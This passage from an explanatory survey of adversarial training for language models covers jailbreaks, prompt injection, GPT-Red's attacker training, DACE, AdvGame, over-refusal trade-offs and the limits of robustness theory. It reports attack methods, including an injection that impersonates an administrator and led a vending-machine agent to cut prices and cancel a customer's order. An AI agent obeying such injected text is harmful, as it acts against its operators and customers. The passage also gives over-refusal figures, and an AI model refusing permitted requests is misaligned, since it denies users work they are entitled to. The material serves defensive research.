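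Suppose people get a crossword solution by asking directly 70% of the time and by asking for a story 30% of the time, while the diffusion model produces 90% direct requests and 10% stories. The total variation is 0.2. If the loss is 0.1 on direct requests and 3 on stories, the average loss is 0.97 on people's prompts and 0.39 on the diffusion model's. The difference of 0.58 is well within the bound, which is 2 when *M* is 5. Training on the diffusion model's prompts would make the model being trained look safer than it is, because too few of them ask for stories.

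Hu and colleagues did not measure *ε*, which would require knowing the true distribution of prompts. Total variation is at most 1, and at *ε* = 1 the bound is trivial, because any two averages between −*M* and *M* differ by at most 2*M*. The assumption that the loss stays between −*M* and *M* is also doubtful, because the loss has no limit without cut-offs. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that CAT had used because robustness improved without them.

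The theorem also describes prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, but DAT keeps only the most effective 16 out of every 1,000. It concerns an average over natural prompts, while an attacker can choose the worst one. The bound is a reason to expect that a more realistic generator will help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained models.

#### How well it worked

The case for DAT therefore rests on experiments. Hu and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a different benchmark from the one used in training. The attacks included one that scrambles and alters the text at random 1,000 times, and one that samples prompts from a diffusion model. The results for Llama3-8B were:

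| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random alterations | Diffusion sampling | Best-of-all attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's best-of-all rate is 36%, less than half the 77% of the next best method, MixAT. However, Akhondzadeh and colleagues later measured 47% for DAT with other attack settings. Both parts of DAT are necessary. Without the embedding search, the model resisted diffusion prompts but not random alterations.

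DAT's advantage over MixAT comes entirely from the sampling attack, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training. Without that attack, the best-of-all rate would be between 4% and 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, based on the other success rates, including at most 2% for repeatedly sampling answers to the plain request. MixAT may well be more robust against those other attacks. The sampling attack is still a serious test, because its prompts also worked on other models much more often than GCG's did. Dékány and colleagues had measured a best-of-all rate of only 15% for the same MixAT model, so adding one new kind of attack can greatly change how safe a model looks.

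DAT became more robust with more prompts: the success rate of the sampling attack fell from 54% with 1 prompt per behaviour to 22% with 16. The main results list a 32% success rate for 16 prompts, so the two experiments probably used different settings. Hu and colleagues present the improvement as evidence for their theorem, but the theorem is about how realistic the diffusion model is, not how many samples developers draw from it.

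The choice of prompts mattered even more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 prompts most likely to produce the harmful answer and another on the 16 least likely. With both models adjusted to comply with harmless requests equally often, the first withstood the sampling attack on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. A model trained on a single likely prompt per behaviour withstood it on 46%, more than the model trained on 16 unlikely ones. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that attack success is a poor guide, because Sinha's team compared different methods of generating attacks, while Hu's compared prompts from the same generator.

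DAT reduced Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 66% to 46%, the same as CAT. It also generates no prompts for harmful answers that aren't on the initial list. The training texts were at most 128 tokens long, which leaves out long stories and most extended conversations.

### What each source finds and misses

None of these methods trains an attacker to get better at breaking the model, as self-play does. The table compares the sources of examples:

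| Source of examples | Study | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid attackers | Ganguli and colleagues | Failures that people discover in conversation, including kinds nobody listed | Failures that only an expert would recognise, and ideas the most active workers didn't have |
| Attacks in real use | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Tactics that users actually try | Attacks that nobody has tried yet or that attackers keep secret |
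| Imitated human attacks | Sinha and colleagues | Variations on known human attacks | Tactics absent from the original attacks |
| Token search during training | Mazeika and colleagues | Unreadable suffixes that people wouldn't write | Persuasive paraphrases and many human-written jailbreaks |
| Paraphrases with embedding search | Dékány and colleagues | Persuasive rewordings and inputs close to them | Some suffixes, and many prompts sampled from diffusion models |
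| A grid of topics and styles | Samvelyan and colleagues | A working attack for most listed combinations | Unlisted topics and styles, and further weaknesses within a cell |
| Prompts sampled from harmful answers | Hu and colleagues | Natural ways of asking for a listed answer | Unlisted answers, long prompts and, without embedding search, scrambled text |

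## Training an attacking model alongside the defender

Developers can also train a second language model to write attacks, and keep training it while the model it attacks improves. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting a crossword solution out of the newspaper's assistant, and writes an input. The defender answers. Automatic checks or a judge then assign a reward to each side, and reinforcement learning updates both models. If *s* is the goal, *x* the attacker's input and *y* the defender's answer, the two models pursue

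$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_A(s,x,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(s,x,y)\big]$$

where *φ* stands for the attacker's weights and *θ* for the defender's. If *R_A* always equals −*R_D*, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. The two objectives then combine into the min-max formula, with the attacker taking over the inner search. GCG starts a new search for each prompt, whereas a trained attacker can apply what it learned on earlier goals to a new one.

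Using one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). According to *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), such early work showed that language models could write test cases automatically, but the cases lacked variety and finding failures took many queries. Later methods gave the attacker feedback from its target, and the most recent ones train both models.

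### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red is an attacking model from OpenAI, which calls its training the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety. It has mostly practised prompt injection. Suppose its goal is again to get a poem about the sea from an assistant that should be summarising a recipe page. The training loop in *GPT-Red* has seven steps:

1. Pick a task, with its conversation and files, and pick one of several defenders.
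2. Pick the attacker's goal and the place where it may write, here the recipe page. Show the attacker a limited amount of information, such as the user's latest message.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and then submit one attack. Only the submitted attack counts.
4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. Insert the attack into the page and let the defender continue from there.
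6. Calculate the rewards from whether the poem appeared and whether the user got the summary.
7. Update the attacker and the defender.

The validity check stops the attacking model from earning rewards for attacks a real attacker couldn't carry out. The model may change a single tool result or a few unprotected files, but not the user's own settings. Programs and language models also reject attacks that break rules about format or length. In jailbreak training, the checks reject conversations that no plausible user would have, and requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation of it.

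The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. The attacker succeeds if the defender writes the poem, while the defender succeeds only if it ignores the injection and finishes the summary. If the defender produces neither, both sides fail, so it can't succeed just by refusing to work.

An attacker does considerably better when it can revise its attack after each reply. OpenAI compared an attacker that could do this with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could revise found more successful attacks, and its lead grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variations at once, and to find a secret number by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

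In smaller experiments, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model given written instructions, a fixed model that could also revise its drafts, and a model that kept training. Defenders that faced this last attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests outside their training.

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model in the GPT-5 series. The defenders included earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

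### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. It replaced the injections people had written with new ones from GPT-Red, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote attacks without querying the defender, and better when it could revise its drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the people did. OpenAI cautions that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

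GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fabricated information to make a message seem to come from an administrator.

### What it did for GPT-5.6

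OpenAI added attacks from GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks. It had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. All of the following results are OpenAI's own:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks and tasks held back from training | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and up to 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Attack success below 4% |
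| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted 100%, after a person overruled one apparent success |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

For the tests in the top row, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area and left programming tasks out of the attack training, so some of the resistance carried over to a kind of task which that training had not covered.

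The perfect score on human attacks is less informative, because people wrote those attacks against older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks in the competition's scenarios, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. OpenAI says it measured over-refusal but gives no figures for it in the paper.

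### Strategy collapse and forgetting

An attacker that earns rewards only for success has little reason to try anything new once it finds an attack that works. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, give a formal definition of this strategy collapse. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of risk and 10 attack styles, taking the styles from *Rainbow Teaming*. If *p_b* is the share of attacks that fall into cell *b* of a grid with *N* cells, the attacker has collapsed when

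$$\frac{-\sum_b p_b\log p_b}{\log N} \;<\; \tau$$

for some chosen limit *τ*, with most attacks concentrated in a few cells. The left side is 1 when the attacker uses all cells equally and 0 when it uses only one. Suppose an attacker on the crossword assistant has three strategies: stories, translations and spelling puzzles. If 98% of its attacks are stories and the other two make up 1% each, the value is about 0.10.

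The defender can have a related problem. As the attacker moves on to new methods, the defender stops seeing the old ones and may become vulnerable to them again. Yu and colleagues define this adversarial forgetting with

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

where *H* contains the attacks that succeeded at the earlier time *t₀*, and ASR is the chance that an attack succeeds at the given time. The defender has forgotten if *F* exceeds a small tolerance.

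This definition can miss cases where the defender improves and then gets worse. Suppose a story attack works 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 5 and 60% in round 10. The defender has lost most of what it learned, yet *F* between rounds 1 and 10 is −20 percentage points, which counts as an improvement. Comparing round 10 with the defender's best earlier result would show the loss.

### An attacker that found two templates

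He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, observed strategy collapse. They used RL-Hammer, an existing method that trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, to write injections against the small model Qwen3-4B. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these injections and standard ones. The attacker's examples were concentrated on just two templates.

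| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of five held-out attack templates | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Success of one of these, the InjecAgent template | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Success of an attack that evolves injections by repeated search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Training reduced the average, but the two templates the attacker found are among the five held-out attacks that He and colleagues list. That may explain why the average fell while the InjecAgent template succeeded more often. The model also became noticeably worse at ordinary work.

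In this experiment, the attacker trained against a frozen model. A defender that learns during the game would eventually resist the two templates and force the attacker to look for others. OpenAI saw this happen in GPT-Red's smaller runs. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist an attack, and more complex attacks appeared later in training. But in OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning.

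### Rewards for variety

The simplest way to reward variety is to penalise attacks that resemble earlier ones. Tan and colleagues measure resemblance by comparing the attacks' wording and embeddings. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can avoid such a penalty by rephrasing the same trick.

He and colleagues instead compare the strategies behind the attacks. A language model describes how each injection tries to pass as part of the task, and an algorithm condenses these descriptions into a short dictionary of known strategies. A judge then scores from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains a new attack, and the variety reward is

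$$r=1-\frac{\text{score}-1}{4}$$

An attack gets a bonus of 0 if the dictionary explains it completely and 1 if the dictionary doesn't explain it at all. The dictionary is updated every 50 training steps, so a new strategy loses its bonus once the attacker has used it successfully.

The direct evidence for this reward is suggestive at best. He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on a kind of attack left out of its training. Between the first and last phases, that attack's success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. But the two runs started from different defender checkpoints, and their final success rates differed by only five points.

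DACE gives a bonus to attacks in parts of the grid that the attacker has neglected. The bonus is the amount by which a new attack would even out the distribution of all successful attacks so far, divided by the largest amount that any single attack could. Suppose the archive for the crossword assistant contains six stories, three translations and one spelling puzzle. Another spelling puzzle would get the full bonus of 1, another translation would get about 0.19 and another story would get nothing. Failed attacks get half the bonus, so exploration is still rewarded.

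Yu and colleagues compared DACE with *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55. But the measure in the formal definition of collapse hardly differed, at 0.72 for DACE and 0.71 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker used most of the additional cells only rarely. DACE's attacker also states its own strategy, while MAGIC's attacks had to be labelled afterwards, so the labels came from different sources.

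### Replaying old attacks

To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks into the defender's training. For each attack in its archive, it keeps count of successes *s* and failures *f*, and estimates the chance that the attack still works as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack with one success and no failures gets an estimate of 0.67, and one with nine successes and one failure gets 0.83. The counts shrink a little every round because old results become less reliable as the defender changes. DACE favours attacks with high estimates, but it draws at random from the range of plausible values, so it also retests attacks with few results. It discards an attack only after several trials suggest that the attack no longer works.

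DACE's defenders kept their resistance to old attacks. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, no success rate exceeded 1.88%. They didn't compare these defenders with ones trained without replay, so the test doesn't show that replay was responsible.

DACE as a whole did better than MAGIC against automated attacks that weren't used in training. The average success rate across five such attacks and the unmodified requests was 11.3 percentage points lower on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.3 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained a serious weakness. When an attacker could try ten strategies for each harmful request, at least one worked on 79.1% of requests against DACE, 85.4% against MAGIC and 94.9% against the original Qwen model.

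### Several defenders at once

OpenAI's main remedy for strategy collapse was to train GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that resist different kinds of attack. An attack that works on one may fail on another, so the attacker has to learn each defender's weaknesses. In an early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that GPT-Red found against one model often failed on the other eight.

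Training the defenders matters too. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became better at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against other models and was more likely to repeat itself. When both were trained, later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender.

### One model or two

A single model can be trained as both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that gives the two roles opposite rewards. Sharing weights saves memory, but Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles pull the weights in conflicting directions. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to use as a defender.

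Paulus and colleagues also object to zero-sum rewards. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither safe nor useful. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker's goal is more specific. It must get the defender to comply with harmful requests and decline harmless ones. The defender's goal is to decline harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, and gibberish helps neither side. A judge also checks that the attacker has kept the meaning of the original request.

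MAGIC uses separate models but keeps the safety part of the rewards zero-sum. Like AdvGame, it includes harmless requests, so its attacker can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. The attacker therefore searches for over-refusal as well, whereas most of the methods in earlier sections use ordinary examples to try to prevent it.

The evidence on shared weights comes from Self-RedTeam's competitors. Paulus and colleagues tested several versions of their method on Qwen2.5-7B, using three collections of existing jailbreaks. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer:

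| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The version of AdvGame with numerical scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam. Its judge also scores each answer individually, but it separates the players and changes their goals. It was much safer than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and only slightly safer on the other two tests, so much of AdvGame's advantage must come from other changes. These include using a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one, and generating the training texts with a running average of the models' recent weights, which makes training more stable. Removing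 this average did more damage than keeping the attacker fixed.

AdvGame's advantage also depended on the attack. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded on 37.2% of requests against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. GCG, which adds unreadable suffixes, succeeded about equally often against both, at 23.4% and 25.3% respectively. Paulus and colleagues designed their attacker to write natural language, so its training didn't include such suffixes. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame reduced compliance with harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks from 98.8% to 69.9%, so including harmless requests in training doesn't always prevent over-refusal.

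Wen and colleagues found that training the attacker in MAGIC mainly helped the defender avoid unnecessary refusals, whereas in AdvGame it mainly reduced harmful answers. In MAGIC, a defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% when both models were trained. However, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded less often against the defender trained with a frozen attacker, at 12.7% compared with 19.8%.

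### What an equilibrium would guarantee

OpenAI hopes for a cycle in which stronger attackers produce more robust models, which then train even stronger attackers. In game theory, such a contest may settle into an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Wen and colleagues use a strict version of this idea. Their equilibrium requires the defender to give the best possible answer to every input, including inputs that the attacker never sends:

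$$p^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{for every } x$$

Suppose a reward *r_D* of zero or more means the answer is safe, and every input has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal. A defender that maximises its reward on every input then scores at least as well as that safe answer, so all of its answers are safe. An ordinary equilibrium is weaker, because it only requires the defender to do well on average against the inputs the attacker sends.

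The proof assumes a defender that responds perfectly to every possible text, which is the hardest part to achieve. In practice, the attacker selects the inputs the defender trains on, so inputs it never finds can remain dangerous. It doesn't change which answer to a given input is best. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward, which includes any errors the judge makes.

AdvGame's equilibrium offers less protection, because its objective also penalises the defender for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to

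$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_D/\beta}$$

where *p_ref* is the original model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model complies with a jailbreak half the time, and a refusal earns 0.5 more reward than compliance. With *β* = 0.1, the defender would still comply about 0.7% of the time, so 100 independent tries would have roughly a 49% chance of success.

### Why training may not get there

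Wen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium for large language models, so they approximate one by training the two models in turn, freezing one while they train the other. This kind of training can cycle. Suppose the crossword assistant learns to resist stories but forgets how to resist translations. The attacker switches to translations, the assistant learns to resist those but forgets how to resist stories, and the attacker switches back. Replaying old attacks can stop the cycle if the assistant can resist both at once.

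A game can also seem to settle because the attacker has stopped working. Wen and colleagues saw the success rate against their defender level off and concluded that the game was approaching an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues later tested MAGIC's attacker on four other models as well, with 600 harmful requests:

| Attacker | Success against its own defender | Average success against four other models |
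|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% (MAGIC), 10.3% (DACE) | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 67.7% |

By step 300, DACE's and MAGIC's attackers both rarely beat their own defenders. DACE's attacker was still effective against other models, but MAGIC's had become worse than an untrained one. Developers who looked only at an attacker's success rate against its own defender could therefore mistake a broken attacker for a robust defender.

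A strong defender can also make it hard for the attacker to learn. MAGIC and DACE reward each attack by comparing it with others written for the same request, so the attacker learns little when every attack in the group fails. The REINFORCE search had the same problem when every sampled answer was harmless. DACE's bonus for neglected strategies partly addresses this, as do weaker defenders in a population like GPT-Red's. OpenAI expects more robust models to give its attackers a better learning signal, but that depends on the attackers still succeeding some of the time.

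If the judge stays fixed, the attacker and the defender may both learn to exploit its mistakes. Tan and colleagues train the judge as a third player, using labels decided by a vote among several other models. The judge distinguishes harmful answers, plain refusals and safe answers that also help, and the defender gets the highest reward for the last of these. Over 16 rounds, the attacker's success rate against an unchanged Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. In ten rounds, the largest defender's failure rate on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. However, more rounds don't correct labelling errors that most of the voting models may share.

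## How much can be covered

Adversarial examples from people, search programs or a trained attacker are only a sample of the inputs that make a model fail. Coverage is how much of a stated space of possible failures the sample represents. The same examples can represent most of one space and almost none of another, so anyone making a claim about coverage has to name the space.

### Four kinds of coverage

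Four spaces matter for a model that writes text. The table applies them to the newspaper's crossword assistant.

| Coverage of | Meaning | Crossword assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Share of all the prompts that anyone could submit | Every string short enough for the assistant to read |
| Likely inputs | Share of actual use, with common prompts counting for more than rare ones | The messages that readers send in a typical month |
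| Attack strategies | Share of the different ways to get a forbidden answer | Asking directly, asking for a story, asking for one letter at a time |
| Answer prefixes | Share of the partly written answers that the model might have to continue | "Sure, 7 across is" and every other opening |

Suppose developers train the assistant on 10,000 direct requests for solutions, each about a different clue, and always use the same refusal as the target. If 70% of the readers who want a solution ask for it directly, these examples represent the likely attacks fairly well. But they contain only one strategy, and the toward term trains the model only on the prefixes of one refusal. Ten examples that each use a different trick would cover more strategies but a smaller share of the attacks readers actually make.

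### Possible inputs

There are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 3 × 10²³ different five-token suffixes can be added to a single request, and a computer testing a million of them every second would need about 10 billion years. The roughly 228,000 attempts that Akhondzadeh and colleagues make in each training round would cover less than one part in 10⁸⁸ of the possible 20-token suffixes.

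Any robustness beyond the training examples therefore has to come from generalization, where training on some inputs also changes the model's behaviour on others. For example, models trained against small changes to embeddings resist many text attacks that were absent from their training. It remains unclear how far this protection extends.

Image classifiers also have too many allowed inputs to list, but researchers can agree on which inputs are allowed. Rando and colleagues explain that resisting small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for general robustness, so it gives researchers a common basis for comparing defences. A certificate can cover every allowed change to a picture without listing them all. Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences for language models, because neither harm nor the set of allowed prompts has a formal definition. Some attackers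 can also retrain a model or remove some of its weights, which no set of prompts can represent.

### Behaviours that keep some probability

One theoretical argument suggests that generalization can never finish the job. If training leaves a forbidden behaviour any probability at all, the argument goes, some prompt will bring the behaviour back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim from four premises:

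1. Every sentence has a score between −1 and 1 for the behaviour in question, where −1 is the worst.
2. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved component *P₋* and a well-behaved component *P₊*, so that *P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊*. The weight *α* may be tiny but is above zero.
3. The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt.
4. The two components remain distinguishable. When the bad component writes a text, each new sentence is more likely under the bad component than under the good one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds *β* on average.

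The proof rests on the way a prompt changes the weights in the mixture. After a prompt *s*, the weight of the bad component is

$$\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the crossword assistant is a mixture of a strict component and an indiscreet one, and the indiscreet one has a weight of one in a million. An attacker starts the prompt with a passage in which someone gives away one solution after another. If *β* is 2 and each sentence is about 7.4 times as likely under the indiscreet component as under the strict one, the odds of the indiscreet component rise by a factor of 7.4 with every sentence. The two components have about equal weight after seven sentences, and after ten the indiscreet one has nearly 500 times the weight of the strict one.

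Theorem 1 states how many sentences are enough to push the model's average score below *γ + ε*:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

With *β* = 2 and *ε* = 0.1, this comes to about nine sentences when *α* is one in a million and about 16 when *α* is one in a trillion. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds only seven sentences to the attack. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't help much either, since choosing the best of 100 adds between two and three sentences.

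Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy of it to show an undesirable behaviour and used text from the copy as the attack. They predicted from their estimates of *α* and *β* that about three sentences would be enough, and the original model's behaviour deteriorated at a similar length. They also found that *β* was about five times smaller for the version without safety training, so they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. Multiplying both ln(1/*α*) and *β* by five would leave the formula's main term unchanged.

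The theorem requires much more than a nonzero probability of the behaviour. Suppose the crossword assistant gave away the solution at random in one answer per million, whatever the prompt. The behaviour would have nonzero probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because this assistant has no component that consistently behaves badly. A long run of sentences that give away the solution would be far too improbable for any fixed *α*.

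So the theorem applies to a model whose failures go together, like those of a character it can be induced to play. Many jailbreaks work by asking the model to play such a character. Wolf and colleagues also found that Llama models represent good and bad examples of a behaviour in separate clusters, which is consistent with the model being such a mixture but doesn't prove it. Adversarial training might only shrink *α*, in which case the theorem predicts that somewhat longer attacks will work. It might also teach the model to stay well behaved after reading badly behaved text, and then the old mixture would no longer describe the model.

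The theorem is also limited to the next sentence, whereas a harmful answer may need many sentences to be useful. It allows prompts of any length, so a strict length limit could in principle block the attack, although nine sentences would fit within almost any practical limit. It assumes that only the prompt influences the model after training, so it doesn't cover systems that adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.

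### Short attacks and long attacks

In attacks that add a suffix to the prompt, longer suffixes give attackers more options, but searching for them during training takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that to resist suffixes of length *M*, developers only need to train on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to √*M*.

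The theory replaces the language model with a much simpler one, a transformer with a single layer and no nonlinear steps inside it. Its prompt contains *N* solved examples of a regression problem, followed by *M* more examples that the attacker may shift by a limited distance, and then a question. The model answers with a number. If each example consists of *d* numbers, the average squared error under attack is at most

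$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\right)$$

where *O* leaves out constant factors. The length of the attack appears only in the last term. If attackers go from 30 altered examples to 120, √*M_test* doubles, so doubling *M_train* keeps the term the same.

The last term can be large even if it is kept constant. If *M_train* equals √*M_test*, it is of the order of *N*². The formula is also an upper limit on the error, so the actual error needn't follow it. Every question in this simple problem has one correct number as its answer, so the theory doesn't cover the difficulties of open-ended output.

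The experiments on real chatbots are therefore the more important evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five models with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the success rate rose with √*M_test*/*M_train* on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20 tokens reduced success by at least 30% in all of their suffix tests, even at 120 tokens. This training took 13.8 hours for the chatbot Vicuna, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

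The pattern was weaker for four other suffix attacks that training didn't include. On Llama 3, none of the four showed a significant correlation. In some cases this was because the attacks had almost stopped working, which left little variation to explain.

Longer training suffixes hardly helped against PAIR, which adds no suffix:

| Suffix length in training | PAIR success on Vicuna | PAIR success on Qwen2.5-7B |
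|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Training on suffixes of only five tokens gave considerable protection against PAIR, which doesn't use a suffix, but increasing the length to 50 tokens brought no further improvement. DeepInception, another attack without a suffix, stopped working completely on both models once the training suffixes had 20 tokens. Adversarial training thus generalizes fairly predictably to longer versions of one strategy, but how well it generalizes to a different strategy depends on which one it is.

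### Likely inputs and random tests

Developers can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use without listing every input, because a random sample of that use is enough. Suppose they test 10,000 random prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

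$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0003$$

The failure rate is therefore probably no higher than 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is 3/*n*.

A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Small benchmarks support much weaker claims. If an attack succeeds on none of the 100 requests in a test, its true success rate on similar requests could still be 3%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues add that a result of zero only means their particular search found nothing, and that another random start or a longer search might succeed.

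The calculation also assumes the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses 15% of them, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.035%. A more serious problem arises if the test prompts differ from those users send later, because the limit then doesn't apply to the users' prompts.

The limit means very little against an attacker, because random tests measure an average over prompts and an attacker chooses the prompt. Suppose the crossword assistant gives away solutions whenever a prompt ends with a particular string of 20 random tokens. Ordinary readers will practically never type that string, so even 300 million random tests would find no failures, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. The bound 2*Mε* behind DAT has the same limitation, since it also concerns an average over prompts.

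Hu and colleagues have a practical reason to focus on likely prompts, since a limited training budget can't include every prompt and many people will try the common ones. They distinguish between likely prompts, which would get a harmful answer from many models because the prompt and answer naturally occur together in text, and prompts that exploit a quirk of one model.

### Forecasting rare failures

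A test with one answer per prompt can miss large differences in risk. Two prompts may both produce a refusal even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

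The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger deployment will contain riskier ones. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. This is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimate these from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, then extend the curve to the size of the deployment.

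Suppose a developer measures the values in the first two rows of the table below. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts halves −ln *Q*, so the power law predicts that each further tenfold increase will also halve it.

| Number of prompts | −ln *Q* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 | 18% |

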